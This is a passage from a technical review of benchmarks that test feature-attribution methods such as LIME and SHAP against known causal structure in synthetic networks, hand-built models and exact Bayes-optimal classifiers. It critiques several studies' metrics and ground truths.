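- Confounders: T affects the target, and the other relevant features affect both T and the target.
- Effects of the target: T is the only cause, and the target has several effects among the inputs.
- Mediators: T affects the target only through other features.

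Many datasets also contain irrelevant features with no arrows. The ground truth is each feature's coefficient in the outcome equation, or T's total effect in the mediator family, converted to shares.

Ashrafi Asli trained neural networks with one, two and five hidden layers of 100 units each. He wanted them to fit the data as closely as possible so that errors in the explanations would not come from a poor classifier. Their average accuracies were 94%, 97% and 98%. The explanations hardly changed with the number of layers, so he reports results mainly for two layers. In this table, the first number in each cell is for LIME and the second is for SHAP. The treatment error is the absolute error for T alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

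| Family | Total error | Treatment error | Kendall's tau | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Confounders, T strongest | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.90 | 1 / 1 |
| Confounders, T similar | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.80 |
| Confounders, T weakest | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.26 | −0.12 / −0.11 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
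| Effects of the target | 1.99 / 1.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Mediators | 1.25 / 1.25 | 0.60 / 0.60 | −0.02 / −0.02 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

Ashrafi Asli concludes that explanations of a black-box model do not reliably show what matters in the underlying system unless all features cause the outcome independently. He found no significant difference between LIME and SHAP.

The tau column is the least reliable part of the table. The thesis illustrates the score with four causes and two irrelevant features. In its first example, an explainer places one irrelevant feature third but otherwise ranks everything correctly. Of the 14 pairs that count, 12 are in the right order, so the formula gives 0.71, but the thesis prints 0.0714. In the second example, the formula gives 0 and the thesis prints −0.5. Giving the software lists of feature names, which it compares alphabetically, produces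 both printed values. If the same code produced the main results, only a perfect ranking is sure to have received the right tau. This problem does not affect the errors and reciprocal ranks.

### Direct causes: good on average, with odd exceptions

The best example in the thesis has eight direct causes and one irrelevant feature. LIME's shares of credit differ from the true shares by 0.05 in total, and both methods rank the irrelevant feature last. In another dataset, with one cause and four irrelevant features, LIME gives the cause 95% of the credit and SHAP gives it 97%.

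Other cases are less convincing. For three causes with true shares of 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21, SHAP gives 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. The order is right, but the total error is 0.46, compared with 0.25 if each cause were given a third. The reciprocal rank of 0.84 also implies that the strongest cause was not ranked first in between 16% and 31% of the datasets.

The strangest case has three causes and four irrelevant features:

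| | T | W0 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression coefficients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| LIME on the neural network | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| SHAP on the neural network | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

A logistic regression trained on the same data recovered the true shares, and so did LIME and SHAP when applied to it. When applied to any of the three neural networks, however, both methods missed most of W0's share.

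Differences in units are unlikely to be the reason, because they would also have distorted SHAP's explanation of the regression. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with an accurate network. Two linear rules through the origin, applied to independent, standardised normal features, agree on a share 1 − θ/π of the points, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. A rule with SHAP's weights is 34 degrees from the true rule, so it would classify only 81% of the points correctly, though unbalanced classes could raise this figure. The networks averaged at least 94% accuracy across all datasets, but these particular networks may have done worse. If they didn't, LIME and SHAP must both have misdescribed them in nearly the same way.

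### Confounders: bias or units?

When the data included confounders, LIME and SHAP attributed far more importance to T than its coefficient warranted. In one dataset, the true shares were 0.326 for T and 0.308 for the strongest confounder, but SHAP assigned them 0.709 and 0.060. T often ranked first even when it was the weakest cause. Ashrafi Asli describes this as an extreme bias towards the treatment.

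The perfect reciprocal rank in the second row of the table is also less impressive because T is the strongest cause in all of those datasets, so a method that always named T would get the same score. One of those datasets had two confounders with true shares of 0.200 and 0.012. SHAP gave them 0.013 and 0.004, and it gave the irrelevant features 0.003 or 0.004.

Much of the apparent bias could come from units. When SHAP uses marginal expectations, the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation σ_i, the mean absolute value is therefore

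$$E|\phi_i| = |w_i|\,\sigma_i\sqrt{2/\pi}$$

The thesis uses w_i alone as its ground truth, which agrees with SHAP's values only if all features have the same spread. The standard LIME software also rescales each column or divides it into quartiles before fitting its linear model, so its results depend on spread too.

The thesis describes every feature as having a standard deviation of 1. But its description of the data resembles linear_dataset, a function in DoWhy that gives only the confounders that spread. It computes the treatment as noise plus a weighted sum of the confounders, which gives a standard deviation of

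$$\sigma_T = \sqrt{1 + \sum_j c_j^2}$$

where c_j is the effect of confounder j on the treatment. An older version of the code, published by PyWhy, the organisation behind DoWhy, sets the upper limit for the confounders' coefficients at half the treatment's. Ashrafi Asli reports the same limit for his first group of confounder datasets. With a treatment coefficient of 10 and five confounders, σ_T would typically be about 6.5.

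The thesis does not report the treatment's spread, but its printed examples allow a rough check. In this dataset, T is the weakest of six causes. The second row shows the shares that global SHAP should give if T's standard deviation were 10 and the others' were 1:

| | T | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0 |
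| Coefficients times spread | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Adjusting for spread reduces LIME's total error from 0.69 to 0.13, and SHAP's from 0.71 to 0.43. SHAP fits less well, partly because it assigns about as much importance to the irrelevant feature as to the confounder C2.

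The factor of 10 was chosen to fit the example, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The two earlier examples would need factors of about 19 and 11 to match SHAP's ratio between T and the strongest confounder. Large coefficients could produce such factors, and DoWhy's own usage examples set the treatment coefficient to 100. But the confounders also influence T, which makes T correlate with them, so a classifier might use T partly as a stand-in for the confounders. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with standardised features.

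If spread is the main reason, the explainers measured something other than the ground-truth coefficient, which is the effect of one extra unit of T. In the example, T has the smallest effect per unit but would have the largest per standard deviation. A person choosing between interventions might need either measure, depending on whether one unit of T is as easy to change as one unit of a confounder.

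### Effects of the target and mediators

Differences in units can't as easily explain the mismatch with the ground truth in the other two families. When the inputs included effects of the target, the only cause, the treatment T, received about 1% of the credit or less. The total error is close to its maximum of 2, but it isn't separate evidence from the treatment error. With one true cause, any credit that T loses goes to features that should have none, so the total error is about twice the treatment error.

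In the printed example, T has a true share of 1, and there are three effects of the target and three irrelevant features:

| | T | N0 | N1 | N2 | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.008 | 0.366 | 0.009 to 0.017 |
| SHAP | 0.007 | 0.524 | 0.006 | 0.397 | 0.004 |

N0 and N2 receive nearly all the credit. N1 is also an effect of the target but receives even less than T, so being an effect is not enough for a variable to receive credit.

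A likely reason is that several inputs carry almost the same information. The thesis generates the outcome as a number and only then converts it into classes. If the effects depend on that number and contain little noise, N0 alone can identify the class almost perfectly, and the classifier gains little from T or N1. Neural networks trained on raw data also tend to rely on columns with large values, and variance often grows along the arrows of a linear Bayesian network. With more noise in the effects, T would get some credit. In the five-node network, where Y is binary and C is a noisy effect of it, M keeps 48% of the credit.

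Mediators make the treatment, T, redundant for prediction, as the theorems in the previous section imply. In the printed example, T has a true share of 0.656, but LIME gives it 0.012 and SHAP 0.007. Ashrafi Asli accepts that a low score for T makes sense when the classifier already has the mediators, but still counts it as an error because T has a large total effect.

The ground truth in this family counts the same influence twice, once for T and once for the mediators, as the CATEs in the five-node network do. An explainer that assigned each unit of influence to only one feature could not match this ground truth.

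Ashrafi Asli also objects that LIME and SHAP rank the mediators wrongly among themselves, and says this is why tau is about zero. In the printed example, they get only one of the six pairs of mediators wrong. By the thesis's formula, tau for the whole example is 0.52 for LIME and 0.67 for SHAP, far above the reported averages. One example may not be typical, but the gap is another reason to doubt the tau column. The reciprocal rank of 0.33, by contrast, is close to the chance level for a dataset with nine features, as in this example.

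### The same problems with standardised data

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) standardised all variables before training his models, so differences in units could not affect the importances. He built two linear networks with eight features and a continuous target, and drew 10,000 rows from each. In the first network, all eight features are independent causes of the target, each with a coefficient of 1. Linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all gave the features roughly equal importances, as they should.

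The second network has these equations, each with a noise term that is omitted here:

- K = A
- X = C − 2A
- D = −2X
- Y = 2K − D
- F = 3X, G = D and H = 0.5Y

A and C are roots, Y is the target, and F, G and H have no effect on Y. X affects Y only through D. Under the equations, raising X by one standard deviation raises Y by 1.43 standard deviations. This effect is almost as large in magnitude as D's (−1.44) and about twice as large as that of the next strongest cause.

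Vowels then removed inputs one after another and looked at which features had the highest mean absolute Shapley values:

| Removed inputs | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | K, D, H | H |
| H | K, D | C, D |
| H and D | X, G | G |
| H, D and G | X, K | No predictable pattern |

X looks unimportant until D is removed from the inputs, although X's correlation with Y is 0.92. When the inputs include H, an effect of the target, H receives nearly all the importance in the random forest. The failures with mediators and effects of the target therefore do not depend on unequal units.

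The neural network's Shapley values mostly followed the structure of the graph, so someone who knew the graph could have predicted them. The random forest's Shapley values were much harder to predict. These results come from one complex Bayesian network with one set of coefficients, so the difference between the two kinds of model may not hold in general.

Unlike Ashrafi Asli, Vowels judges explanations by whether they reveal which variables are associated with the target, so he counts X's low importance as a failure. To find these variables, he recommends measuring the mutual information between each feature and the target, or using algorithms that infer the causal graph from data.

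Mutual information would solve his problem but not the causal one. In his network, it would rank H first because H's correlation with the target rounds to 1.00. Mutual information also has no sign, and the sign of a correlation can mislead. K raises Y, but their correlation is −0.59 because A, which causes K, also lowers Y through X and D, and this effect is stronger.

### SHAP against exact Shapley values

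An explainer can score low against known causes and still do its own task well. SHAP's task is to estimate the trained model's Shapley values, so testing it requires the exact values as ground truth. XAI-Bench, the library behind *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, makes this possible. It draws features from known distributions, such as a multivariate normal in which every pair of features has the same correlation ρ, and computes the label with a chosen function. Because the distribution is known, the library can calculate how the unknown features are distributed given any set of known ones.

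One experiment used a neural network, a nonlinear label function and ρ = 0.5. It included SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that estimates conditional Shapley values, and a baseline that outputs random numbers. The results are averages over ten trials:

| Score | Random | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exact Shapley values | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
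| Monotonicity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's attribution and the change in the model's output when the feature's actual value is replaced with typical values, given the other features. This score for explanations is unrelated to the faithfulness of a network. Monotonicity is how often, as features are added in order of their attributions, one step changes the output at least as much as the step before. Monotonicity hardly separates good explanations from bad ones here, since random attributions scored just as well as LIME, which scored 0.52.

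SHAP and LIME did similarly well on a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset, where their correlations with the exact Shapley values of a decision tree were 0.83 and 0.75, respectively. On simulated forest-fire data, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78.

SHAPR leads partly because this ground truth uses conditional expectations, which SHAPR estimates. The library also offers marginal expectations, which SHAP's usual approximation estimates. When features correlate, the two can differ, so SHAP can score lower even if it estimates the marginal values correctly.

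The library's experiments also varied ρ, the correlation between features. With a linear label and independent features, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9. As ρ rose to 0.99, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90%. When ρ is 0.99, the other features determine each feature to within about a tenth of its usual spread. Replacing a feature with a typical value then barely changes the output, so the faithfulness score compares attributions with very small changes in output.

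These features have no causal arrows between them, so the results can't show whether an explainer finds causes. They do suggest that SHAP's causal scores are poor largely because Shapley values differ from causal effects, and less because of errors in computing the values.

### Newer tests on random networks

XAI-Bench and the studies by Ashrafi Asli and Vowels date from 2021 to 2023. The closest recent replication is by Flaxman and colleagues, who tested SHAP as a baseline for a new method. They drew 500 random networks of each kind and computed how much the target changes when an intervention moves a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, which avoids the problem with units. The models they explained were boosted decision trees.

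The table gives the correlation between these true effects and the SHAP values, along with the result for a much simpler method that uses only each feature's correlation with the target:

| Type of random network | Features | SHAP | Simple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 5 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 8 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
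| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 13 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Small neural networks as equations | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hidden confounders | 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Continuous and discrete variables | 5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

SHAP scores better than chance in every row, so the near-zero scores in the Alberta thesis are not typical of random networks. The near-zero scores came from network families designed around one difficulty, while a random network mixes direct causes, mediators and effects of the target. SHAP's score also falls as the number of features grows.

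Simple correlation does at least as well as SHAP in every row. Correlation includes the full influence of an indirect cause, while SHAP attributes most or all of that influence to the mediator. Flaxman and colleagues show that in the linear networks, the true effect is exactly twice the correlation when nothing confounds the feature and the target. Correlation still fails for effects of the target, which are highly correlated with the target but have no causal effect on it.

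Flaxman and colleagues also examined small networks, each with one difficulty. In X₁ → X₂ → Y, SHAP gave X₁ little importance even though it affects Y. In other networks, SHAP gave high importance to an effect of the target and to a common effect of the target and another feature. But when a feature was associated with the target only through a common cause that was also an input, SHAP gave it almost no importance. Confounding therefore does not always distort SHAP's scores, and it is a greater risk when the common cause is hidden.

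A second experiment had similar results. The researchers took eight columns at a time from a real dataset, simulated an outcome from them, and added decoys with no effect on it. A linear regression gave almost no weight to decoys that merely correlated with a true cause, with average estimated effects below 0.02. But it estimated effects between 1.0 and 1.9 for decoys computed from the outcome. For a linear model with standardised inputs, global SHAP values are proportional to the sizes of these estimates.

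The problem also appears with real outcomes. In a marketing experiment, a company randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data containing the outcome plus noise. The classifier became almost perfect, and SHAP ranked the added column first.

Colliders, which the Alberta thesis leaves out, can also distort importances. In Martin and Haufe's 3,000 random linear networks of eight features each, adding a second feature to a regression could change the first feature's coefficient when the second was a collider. Intervening on the second feature removed this source of distortion.

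The newer comparisons do not include LIME. Flaxman and colleagues did not test it, and *Causal SHAP* leaves it out to focus on variants of SHAP. None of the studies covered here scores LIME or SHAP against causal effects in networks made up entirely of random probability tables. The closest test is the row with continuous and discrete variables, but its equations are linear. Random tables with several parents consist largely of interactions between those parents, so scores from linear networks may not carry over to them.

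## When an explanation misses, is the classifier or the explainer at fault?

A low score against the network does not show whether the explainer misdescribed the classifier or the classifier learned something other than the causes in the network.

### Perfect accuracy with half the features

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example in which a neural network was trained to separate two classes, with one image per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The researchers counted both objects in each image as the intended features, and the network classified both images correctly.

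They then split each image into two new ones, one with only the centre object and the other with only the edge object. The network classified all the edge images correctly but only 50% of the centre images, which is chance. An explainer that highlighted only the edge objects would describe this network correctly but score lower for missing half of the intended features.

Many datasets allow several equally accurate models that use different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Two training images are an extreme case, and more varied data might have forced the network to use both objects. But the effect also occurs in the five-node Bayesian network (A → M ← B, M → Y → C, with Y as the target). A classifier that copies M, a cause of Y, is right 80.0% of the time, and one that copies C, an effect of Y, is right 80.8%. Even with 10,000 test rows, this difference is only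 about 1.4 standard errors, so a tester can't reliably tell from accuracy which of the two they have trained.

Suppose the trained classifier copies C, and the explainer mistakenly gives M 10% of the credit. With total causal effects as the ground truth, the shares of credit are:

| | A | B | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total causal effects | 0.247 | 0.203 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values, ideal classifier | 0 | 0 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
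| Exact Shapley values, trained classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explainer's output | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

C's attribution should be zero according to the ground truth, but it is 0.90. Shapley values and causal effects differ even for an ideal classifier, and this difference contributes 0.517, which is the fault of neither the classifier nor the explainer. The trained classifier adds 0.483 by ignoring M, and the explainer's mistake subtracts 0.10. The mistake therefore reduces the total absolute error to 1.80, compared with 2.00 for an exact explanation of the same classifier.

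Researchers have three main ways to separate the classifier's errors from the explainer's. They can replace the trained classifier with the exact probabilities from the Bayesian network, build a model by hand, or measure how the trained model responds when its inputs change.

### Explaining the exact posterior

When all the other variables are visible, the probability of the target given the features follows from the network's own tables:

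$$P(Y{=}y \mid x) \propto P(Y{=}y \mid pa(Y)) \prod_{c \in ch(Y)} P(x_c \mid pa(c))$$

The tester computes the right-hand side for y = 0 and y = 1, with Y set to y wherever it is a parent, and divides each result by the sum of the two. LIME or SHAP can then explain this function as if it were a trained model. Since there is no training, any remaining error comes from the explainer or from the choice of ground truth. Wilming and colleagues used the same idea in their formulas for suppressor variables, so poor training cannot explain why the suppressor gets credit there. The logistic regression in the Alberta thesis comes close to this design, since it recovered the true shares almost exactly.

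The calculation takes little compute unless the tester hides variables. It then has to sum over every combination of their values, which can mean 2^h terms for h hidden binary variables, although algorithms that use the graph's structure often need fewer. Continuous variables with nonlinear equations may require numerical approximation.

The main limitation of testing explainers on the exact posterior is that the posterior gives more reliable outputs than a trained classifier. LIME and marginal SHAP query the model on unusual combinations of features, where a trained classifier's output may be arbitrary. An explainer can therefore pass a test that uses the exact posterior and still fail in practice.

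Some explainers also need a neural network's internal slopes, which a probability table doesn't have. For the five-node network there is a simple solution, because the log odds of the target are linear:

$$\log \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid M, C)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid M, C)} = -2.485 + 2.773\,M + 3.045\,C$$

A one-layer neural network with these weights and a sigmoid output is an exact classifier. In larger Bayesian networks, the formula usually needs interaction terms too, for instance when a child of the target has other parents.

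### Explaining a model built by hand

In response to their own example, Zhang and colleagues set a neural network's weights by hand. In their main task, the network must find the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It uses the standard function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 1 if x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6), which does the same for numbers above 5, gives a detector that outputs 1 only when x is 5. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, recognise a colour, and later layers count the pixels of each colour.

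Every coloured pixel changes its colour's count by the same amount, so the researchers know which pixels matter and that they matter equally. One of these models has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half the parameters of a small standard image classifier.

Several explainers passed or failed depending on their settings. The pass mark was 0.5 on the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black image as the reference input but passed with the true background colour, dark grey. LIME's result depended on which algorithm divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong.

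Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier out of logical rules. Its classes depend on which small patterns are present or absent at certain positions. They scored 14 explainers on a scale from 0 to 1, combining how much of the true contribution an explanation recovers with how little it assigns elsewhere. Ignoring the direction of influence, the scores included:

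| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.45 |
| LIME | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 |

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works with any model. The top two methods probably lead partly because the ground truth multiplies the pattern detectors' weights by the pixel values, which is nearly the same calculation as gradient × input.

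No explainer fully showed that an image belonged to a class because certain patterns were absent. The same failure can occur with tabular data. In the five-node network, M = 0 is evidence against Y = 1, but integrated gradients with a reference value of 0 assigns M an attribution of zero whenever M is 0.

*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at the ICPR conference in August 2026, extends this work to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. It again finds that explainers fail to show the role of absent features and describe nonlinear relationships incorrectly. The explainers also highlight every copy of a pattern when only some copies affect the output, and their accuracy differs between pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it.

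Hand-built models give the most control over the mechanism, and Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, use models with known mechanisms as unit tests for explainers. However, someone has to design each mechanism and decide how to divide credit within it. Brandt and his co-authors, for example, give both inputs of an "and" rule full credit, but divide the credit for an "or" rule among the active inputs. Hand-built models also lack many quirks of trained ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence that an explainer is unreliable, but don't treat a pass as proof of reliability.

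### Measuring the trained model's response

The third design keeps the trained model, whatever it has learned, and derives the ground truth from its behaviour. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, introduced a version for artificial images of birds. They remove one part of a bird, such as the beak, and record how the classifier's output changes:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

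The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image without a beak is not new to the classifier. Without such training, a model's output may change simply because an altered input is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this problem by giving their hand-built model components that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked explainers by three common checks that insert, delete or otherwise alter pixels, and compared the rankings with the ground truth. The rank correlations fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a check called Sensitivity-N.

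Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to tabular data, black-and-white images and time series. Their tabular data have three features, each with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

The researchers trained a neural network with three layers of 128 units on about four million rows. It reached an F1-score of 0.98 on 10,000 test rows, but the grid has only about 1.03 million distinct points, so most test rows probably also occur in the training data. To find a feature's true importance in a row, the researchers lowered the feature by one step and measured the change in the network's output, so the ground truth doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. The altered row is still on the grid, so it is no more unusual as an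 input than the original.

For the images, they reduced the FunnyBirds pictures to silhouettes and removed one body part at a time. For the time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance from the centre to each point, so removing a wing from the picture changes part of the series. The classifiers were less accurate here, with F1-scores of 0.89 for images and 0.63 for time series.

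They tested nine explainers, though not all on every kind of data. The first number in each cell is the similarity to the ground truth, which is the total overlap between the two sets of shares and equals 1 for a perfect match. The number in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and equals 0 for a perfect match.

| Explainer | Tabular | Images | Time series |
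|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 (0.09) | 0.38 (1.90) | – |
| LORE | 0.78 (1.20) | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 (1.98) | 0.38 (1.91) | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 (2.01) | 0.38 (1.90) | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 (2.32) | 0.34 (1.55) | 0.01 (5.32) |
| LIME | 0.56 (3.81) | 0.29 (1.22) | 0.44 (0.91) |
| RISE | – | 0.34 (1.92) | 0.52 (0.79) |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | – | 0.42 (1.06) |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | – | 0.39 (1.78) |

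Gradient scores each feature by the size of the output's slope with respect to that feature. LORE explains a prediction with simple rules fitted to similar cases. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a neural network with its activity for a reference input. RISE hides random parts of the input, and T-SHAP adapts SHAP to time series.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer matches the ground truth consistently across the three kinds of data. The image results also depend on the measure used. LIME has the lowest similarity but does best on a third measure of whether important pixels rank above randomly chosen ones, scoring 0.93 where chance is 0.5. LIME seems to find the bird but not the body parts that matter, because the algorithm that segments the image already separates the bird from the background.

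The tabular ranking is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. The ground truth is the change in output after a step of 1/100, which is almost exactly the slope divided by 100, so Gradient's near-perfect score follows from that definition. KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients instead measured the effect of moving each feature from 0 to its actual value, which can differ greatly from the effect of a small step. For example, in the row x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₃ = 0.2, the left side of the labelling formula is 0.616, of which x₁ contributes 0.5, or 81%. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so a small step down in x₁ hardly changes the sum, and x₁ accounts for only about 1% of the combined effect of equal steps in all three features.

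KernelSHAP's low score is unlikely to come from too few samples, because it used 25 and three features have only eight subsets. A simple baseline would have made the scores easier to interpret. If the neural network's output follows the labelling formula, giving each feature a third of the credit would score an average similarity of about 0.7, higher than four of the six explainers.

This design needs only one extra model output per feature, but changing one feature at a time misses features that are redundant with each other. In a row of the five-node network where M and C are both 1, changing either one leaves the ideal classifier's yes-or-no prediction the same, so both would get zero importance. Small steps also fail for decision trees because a tree's output is constant between thresholds, so most steps don't change it. When features correlate strongly, as they often do in a random network,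 changing just one can produce a row unlike any in the training data.

### How good is the classifier?

A tester can also check the classifier directly, without an explainer. The network determines the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach with the available features, called the Bayes accuracy:

$$\mathcal{A}^* = E\left[\max_y P(Y{=}y \mid x)\right]$$

On real data this ceiling is unknown. Theisen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, therefore fitted generative models to standard image datasets and computed the exact ceiling for data from those models. Some leading classifiers came very close to it, but others didn't.

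Measured accuracy can exceed the ceiling by luck. With 500 test rows, the accuracy of the ideal five-node classifier has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points around its true value of 83.4%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this noise by scoring each prediction on its exact probability of being right rather than against one sampled label. It tests language models and other classifiers on short texts about invented cases, such as companies that may default on their debts. Its generating processes are hand-written, but the same scoring works for any network with a computable posterior.

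In one experiment, AI agents had access to the test labels. They could reach 100% measured accuracy by looking up the answers, but their average accuracy against the exact probabilities stayed below the ceiling.

Exact probabilities also help check calibration, meaning whether events with a predicted probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) considers them essential for synthetic calibration tests. But calibration alone is a weak standard, because a classifier that uses only M and predicts 0.8 or 0.2 is perfectly calibrated in the five-node network, although the exact probabilities given both M and C range from 0.077 to 0.966. This classifier's KL divergence from the exact probabilities is 0.137, which equals the part of its expected log loss (a standard penalty for wrong probabilities) that a better classifier could avoid. Dai and colleagues also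 found that, because of sampling noise, a calibration error estimated from sampled labels is positive even for the exact probabilities.

### A random network with 20 features

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Driven Causal Feature Distillation*, used a random network to compare classifiers. They generated a DAG with 20 features and a binary risk label, and sampled 1,000 positive and 9,000 negative rows. Their own method estimates, for each feature value x, the probability of the outcome if an intervention set the feature to x. It then trains a neural network on these estimates instead of the original values.

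| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Causal feature distillation | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of predicted positives that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. They matter more than accuracy here because a classifier that always predicts "no risk" would be 90% accurate.

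Chu and colleagues don't report the best achievable scores, so readers can't tell from the table how much room there is for improvement. Those scores would be especially informative because the method cannot add information. It computes the new feature values from the old ones, so an ideal classifier using the original features would do at least as well. The method can even discard information. If a feature is only an effect of the outcome, intervening on it doesn't change the outcome, so with perfect estimates all its values would become the same number. The method's lead therefore suggests that the other classifiers performed worse than the data allowed, not that they lacked causal information.

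A second experiment used four features, of which only X₀ causes the outcome. In one dataset, recall was 0.92 for the neural network and 0.96 for XGBoost. In another, where a hidden variable also affected X₁, X₂ and X₃, recall fell to 0.65 for the neural network and 0.70 for XGBoost, while the new method's recall fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifiers not using the real cause.

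That may be right, but the best achievable scores are again missing. If the hidden variable affects only those three features, and they neither affect the outcome nor result from it, X₀ alone still contains all the information about the outcome. The best achievable scores would then be the same in both datasets, provided the rule linking X₀ to the outcome stayed the same, and all three classifiers, including the new one, would have made avoidable errors. If the best achievable scores fell, some of the drop was unavoidable. Chu and colleagues cite the need to evaluate explanations as a reason for using synthetic data, but never compare their feature attributions with the random DAG.

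### Does the classifier depend on effects of the target?

A tester can find out whether the classifier or the explainer is at fault by changing how the test data are generated. In the five-node network, the generator can set C by a coin flip instead of using C's table, so C contains no information about Y.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy with C randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Copies M | 80.0% | 80.0% |
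| Copies C | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| Ideal for ordinary data | 83.4% | 63.1% |

The first two classifiers perform almost identically on ordinary data but differ by 30 points after the intervention. The ideal classifier also loses 20 points, so dependence on C is not a sign of poor training. Whether it is a defect depends on how the classifier is used. A classifier can reasonably diagnose a disease from its symptoms, but it will fail if a new drug suppresses the symptoms without curing the disease.

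*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) studies this failure in a network with one arrow, A → B, where a model has to predict A from data that contain traces of both variables. An intervention on B breaks its link with A. Models whose internal representations of A and B still depended on each other after the intervention lost more accuracy when predicting A. On two real datasets, Zhu and colleagues found that models performed similarly on observational data but differed when predicting the results of interventions.

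*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that even if the simplified model behind an explanation has nearly the same loss as the true model on the training data, a modest shift in the data towards rare cases where it is wrong can expose its errors. The same reasoning applies to a trained classifier, and a random network lets the tester create such shifts deliberately.

Newer generators make these tests easier to run. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) randomly samples causal models along with data, causal questions and their correct answers, including answers about interventions. It is designed to evaluate causal machine-learning methods, but a tester could train an ordinary classifier on the same data. The generator in *Use What You Know* (2026) also produces observational and interventional data and gives access to the underlying structural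 causal model.

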